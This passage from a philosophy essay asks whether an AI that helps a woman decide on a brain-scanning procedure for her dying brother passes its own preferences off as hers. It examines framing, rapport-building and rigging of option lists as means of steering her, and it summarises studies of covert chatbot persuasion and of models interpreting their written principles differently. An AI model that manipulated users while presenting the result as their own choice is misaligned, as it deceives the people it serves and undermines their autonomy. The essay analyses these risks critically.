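Like log-convexity, the added principle looks purely formal and produces a single answer, but that answer has consequences Mara may not have expected. If surgeons move a patient's upper brain into a new body, she now has to say that the patient is still in the old body, breathing and unconscious, and that the person who wakes up and asks for his wife is somebody else. She might accept this because the principle seems so clear. But if she is surer that the man who wakes up is the patient than she is of the principle, she should give up the principle, and then the brain and memory repairs are both possible again.

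## Whose preferences a tie-breaker expresses

Mara may still take two repairs seriously and have no principle she trusts for choosing between them. If she asks an AI to choose, it might select the memory repair because of something about her, because its designers preferred that repair, or because the AI prefers it. Its answer could be worded the same way in all three cases.

### A test for smuggling

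An AI is smuggling if it lets its own preferences affect which repair it selects and presents the result as the person's. The first half of this definition allows an exact test: hold the person and the world fixed, vary the AI's preferences, and see whether the selected repair changes. Let s(h, w, a) be the repair that a procedure selects for person h in world w when the AI has preferences a. The procedure passes for that person if

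$$s(h, w, a) = s(h, w, a')$$

for any two sets of preferences a and a′ that the AI might have. If the procedure uses chance, each repair's probability must stay the same instead.

The test has to start from Mara as she was before the AI spoke to her. Otherwise an AI could talk her into the memory repair and then correctly report that this was her view. The test should vary the AI's preferences about survival, replicas and anything else in dispute, but not whether it cares about following instructions. An AI that didn't care might ignore any procedure, so every procedure would fail.

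The AI's knowledge also has to stay the same. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who would rather buy coffee at a bakery than a fast-food place. She could reach the bakery by cutting through an unlocked building, but she thinks it's locked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food. That mistake comes from a bad model of what she knows, not from where the observer likes to buy coffee. An AI that misread Mara in this way would serve her badly, but it wouldn't be smuggling.

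An AI's knowledge is harder to separate from its preferences when no repair is right. The AI might select the memory repair because it gives that repair a 0.7 probability of being right. If no repair is right, that number doesn't estimate anything, so the test should treat it as one of the AI's preferences.

Choosing the tie-breaking rule is also part of the procedure. Description length passes the test once someone has fixed the language in which descriptions are written, but an AI that may choose the language can choose one that favours the repair it prefers.

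### Rules that pass

A rule can pass the test and still express somebody's values. Designers who believe that people are their brains could program the AI to always select the same-brain repair. The AI's preferences would then not affect the choice, but Mara's wouldn't either, and other designers might have given her a different answer.

Tossing a coin between the brain and memory repairs also passes. But someone chose to use a coin, gave the two repairs even odds, and left out the same-organism repair. Using a coin expresses a view, roughly that neither repair has a better claim and that settling the matter is more important than having a reason.

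| How the repair is selected | Can the AI's preferences change it? | Can the designers' preferences change it? | Can Mara's attitudes change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes the repair it likes best | Yes | Yes, through training | No |
| The AI always takes the same-brain repair | No | Yes | No |
| A coin decides between brain and memory | No | Yes, through the odds and the list | No |
| Mara decides after reading a fixed leaflet | No | Yes, through the leaflet | Yes |
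| Mara decides after a long talk with the AI | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related problem, which it calls "normative smuggling". A language model interprets a disputed term by its own criteria instead of the user's reasons, and presents the result as neutral or inevitable. In the paper's example, a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or working well in a team, but the model may confidently name a candidate based on one of these without mentioning the others.

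This definition is broader than the test, because a model's criteria might come entirely from its designers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that agreement between models wouldn't solve the problem, and might make it worse by hiding that there was a choice. They are right, and for the same reason, comparing existing AI systems isn't enough. If all of them liked replicas, they might all select the memory repair, and comparing them would reveal nothing. The test depends on what an AI with different preferences would have selected.

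### Preferences about interpretation

The AI could take its rule from Mara. In *Goodhart*, Steiner recommends learning how people want an AI to model them, and he thinks these preferences need no deep justification. Mara surely has some. She might want an AI to go by what she says when she is rested and to discount what she says to please a doctor. If the AI can correctly identify and follow such preferences, its own don't matter.

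But Mara's preferences about interpretation may conflict. She may want an AI to take her principles seriously and also never to override her strongest feelings, and at the clinic the AI might be unable to do both. Her preferences may also be incomplete. She has probably never considered whether her horror at the scanning machine is a feeling to respect or a reflex to correct for.

These preferences need interpreting as well. Suppose an AI can interpret Mara by her principles or by her feelings. If it uses her principles, it will conclude that she wants to be interpreted that way, since she has often said that feelings mislead people. If it uses her feelings, it will conclude that she prefers that method instead, since she gets angry whenever someone quotes her own words back at her. Whichever method the AI starts with, it will find that Mara approves of that method. If an AI that likes replicas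 may choose where to start, it can choose the method that leads to the memory repair and then tell Mara that it interpreted her as she wished.

Someone else's preferences might settle this choice. If a person's feelings also favoured going by principles, an AI would end up with the same method wherever it started. Steiner admits his approach refers to itself and finds this acceptable. He is right in this person's case, but in Mara's the AI's starting point still determines the answer.

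In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more generally that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, so they can conflict too. Appealing to further preferences to settle those conflicts starts a regress that either continues forever or stops at an arbitrary choice. Treating Mara's preferences about interpretation as final would be one way to stop it.

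The objection is part of a larger argument that no AI can be robustly aligned just by optimising for a formal statement of values. Spizzirri combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't imply what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. And AI changes the world in ways that make old value concepts fit badly. For example, "transparency" might once have meant giving clear explanations, but an AI can learn to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. Spizzirri argues that solving any one of these problems requires having solved the others.

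The regress doesn't support such a general conclusion. As with idealized reflection, it causes trouble only if stopping at different points gives different answers, which might happen at the clinic but not with an appendix operation.

### Asking Mara

The AI could also stop inferring and ask Mara to choose. Her answer would be her own in an obvious sense, but asking passes the test only if her answer doesn't depend on what the AI prefers. An AI that favours the memory repair might ask whether she wants the clinic to save her brother, while one that favours the brain repair might ask whether she wants it to kill him and build a copy. Each question is accurate if the repair it assumes is right.

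The influence could also build up over a much longer period. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get users' consent before taking important steps. It learns to develop emotional rapport with users because they are easier to help when they trust it. Nobody coerces them, but they agree to things they would have refused without that relationship.

In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). The AI's advantage seemed to come from presenting more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

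People may also resist an AI less than they would another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, and were persuaded more as a result. They apparently saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind.

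Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue subtly against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

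Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. In conversations that did, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the chatbot's weak effect, since the researchers estimated an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations even on people who received the covert arguments.

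Mara's conversation would be different, because she raised the subject herself and wants to discuss it at length. In a smaller experiment from the same study, which is closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to give either a balanced account or a more favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the small effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use is not very reassuring for someone who has asked an AI for advice.

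Mara's view of the clinic is probably not settled, and the researchers chose basic income partly because they expected many Americans not to have firm views on it either. But the participants had much less at stake than Mara, and they answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, without a week to think or a sister to argue with. Some may simply have learned about the policy's likely effects, whereas if Mara already knows all the facts about the clinic, an AI could only change what she makes of them. Her love for her brother might make her harder to influence than a voter, or easier if it pulls her both ways. We can't tell which from the experiment, but it suggests that a single conversation could tip someone who is evenly torn.

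Requiring the AI to tell the truth might not help much. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories they were unsure about with models that argued for or against the theories. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, but an instruction to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. That safeguard relies on false theories being hard to defend with accurate information. But an AI could argue for either of Mara's repairs using only true statements, for example by describing the replica's first breakfast at home or the body left in the machine.

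A better safeguard is to check whether the AI's preferences affect Mara's answer. Two AIs with opposite preferences could each explain the choice to her, with a coin toss deciding which goes first. If she would give the same answer in either order, that is good evidence that her answer doesn't depend on either AI. If the order would change her answer, it mostly reflects which AI went first. But nobody could observe both orders, because she can hear the explanations for the first time only once.

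### Rules that avoid choosing

An AI could also try to help Mara without choosing between the repairs. One way is to act only when they all recommend the same thing. This works well for appendicitis. At the clinic the repairs disagree, so the AI does nothing, as the brain repair recommends, and her brother dies unscanned. If he had already booked the scan and the AI had to decide whether to cancel it, doing nothing would let the scan go ahead. So when the repairs disagree, the outcome under this rule is whatever happens by default. The rule also gives power to anyone who controls the list of repairs, because adding an eccentric one can block an action that all the others support.

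Keeping options open is often more useful. If the clinic can scan Mara's brother just as well next week, waiting does little harm under any repair. The AI could also look for new options. If engineers invented a scanner that left the body unharmed, the clinic could store a scan while her brother lived out his remaining weeks. No repair would count the scan as killing him, and finding this option would help Mara more than choosing a repair for her. But there may not be enough resources for every option. If paying for the new scanner meant giving up his nursing care, the AI would have to decide how much each repair's options mattered.

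A third approach is to score every option under each repair and choose the option with the highest average. Suppose Mara's brother has three weeks to live. The clinic could scan him today, never scan him, or scan him near the end, when the scan might fail. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Memory repair | Brain repair | Average | Average with brain scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scan today | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
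| B: never scan | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| C: scan near the end | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

With equal weights, C wins, and it looks like a sensible compromise. But tripling every score on the brain repair makes B win, even though that repair still ranks B first, C second and A last, with the same relative gaps. If we multiply the brain scores by k, the totals are 10 for A, 8k for B and 6 + 5k for C. A wins when k is less than 0.8, C wins when k is between 0.8 and 2, and B wins when k is greater than 2. An AI that could choose k could therefore make any of the three options win.

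Neither repair determines the right value of k. Someone has to judge how bad it would be to lose a brother in one repair's sense compared with losing him in the other's.

A common solution is to rescale the scores so that each repair gives its worst option 0 and its best option 1. C then wins for every value of k, but the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a rival clinic offers an agonising scan that scores 0 on the memory repair and −24 on the brain repair. Nobody would choose it, but it becomes the worst option on the brain repair, which raises A's rescaled score there from 0 to 0.75. A then wins with a total of 1.75, compared with about 1.51 for C and 1 for B. An AI that wanted the clinic to scan Mara's brother today could therefore get that result just by adding the rival's scan to the list.

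Spizzirri makes a similar point about AI systems that keep several objectives instead of combining them into one. Unless one option is best on every objective, such a system can act only by weighting the objectives, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or asking a person to decide. This is a good reason to look for options that are best on all of them.

### How trained models fill gaps

An AI may have no explicit rule for cases like Mara's, but training still gives it some way of extending concepts to new cases, whether or not anyone chose it. Developers write principles to guide this, but the principles need interpreting too. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, models should respect the letter and spirit of instructions, assume an objective point of view and not have an agenda. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of how it trained its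 Claude models on a written constitution. Each time a model revised an answer or compared two answers, it used only one of the constitution's principles. This procedure doesn't settle which principle should take priority when they conflict.

Buyl and colleagues studied how people and models resolve conflicts between principles. They took two collections of paired answers in which people had marked the better one, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the pairs. From these conflicts, the researchers estimated how people and several models ranked the principles.

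A reward model learns to predict people's choices and then scores answers during training. On one collection, a reward model reversed people's ranking for about 14% of the pairs of principles. A small language model reversed it for 69% of the pairs before training with reward models and 71% afterwards. The figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments about the principles, but they suggest that developers can choose the principles, collect people's choices, and still end up with a model that ranks the principles in an order nobody selected.

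Models also interpret individual principles differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%. Without instructions on how to interpret the rules, all five models tended to read them broadly. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, telling the models to use the same interpretive strategy generally made their judgments more consistent. But consistency doesn't show that the strategy is right, and somebody still has to choose it.

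In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers more than 300,000 requests that required trading off one legitimate value against another. In over 70,000 cases, the responses differed substantially across most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models to prioritise emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI to prioritise efficiency.

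Five OpenAI models disagreed with each other in many cases, although the same published specification applied to all of them. One response on whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions emphasised social equity, and another emphasised the market. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether responses complied with the specification, each pair agreed only about 70% of the time.

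None of these studies isolates the effect of a model's preferences, because models also differ in knowledge and ability. Researchers could isolate it by training copies of one model to favour different repairs, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and asking each copy to interpret the same person.

Sometimes different models agree because the evidence contains the answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. Models with different training kept giving the same answers. These results suggest that the text of a contract often leaves judges less room to impose their own preferences when filling gaps than legal scholars have feared.

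The models were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. An AI that relied on similar expectations about people could give Mara the typical person's answer. Her case also differs from the contracts because the parties had already agreed on the missing term, whereas she may never have settled what she thinks about scans.

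### Whether harmless influence is enough

A defender of AI advice might reply that no way of helping Mara decide is neutral. Her sister, her doctor and the clinic's brochure will all influence her. Every description of the scan emphasises some things over others, and even choosing to toss a coin reflects a view about how to decide. On this view, the AI's influence only needs to be harmless.

The reply is right that no rule is free of values, but not every rule expresses the AI's preferences. A coin toss doesn't, and neither does a leaflet with fixed wording, or an answer Mara would give no matter which AI spoke first. Mara can often avoid being influenced by the AI's preferences, even though she can't avoid all influence.

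We also cannot always tell whether an AI's influence is harmless without first choosing a repair. If an AI influences how a family honours its ancestors, and every repair treats the difference as minor, there is little to object to. But an AI that tips Mara towards signing helps save her brother if the memory repair is right, and helps kill him if the brain repair is right.

The AI could also tell Mara that several repairs fit her judgments, which one it favours, and how the others differ. It would then no longer be smuggling in its own preference as hers, but it could still influence her. In the basic income experiment, people the chatbot openly tried to persuade could easily tell what it was doing, and they changed their minds far more than those it tried to persuade covertly.

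A widely used AI could also influence many families in the same direction. One person's sister may favour the brain repair while another's favours the memory repair, so their influences partly cancel. If thousands of families consulted an AI that slightly favoured the memory repair, more of them would choose the scan, even if no single family could tell that the AI had affected its choice.
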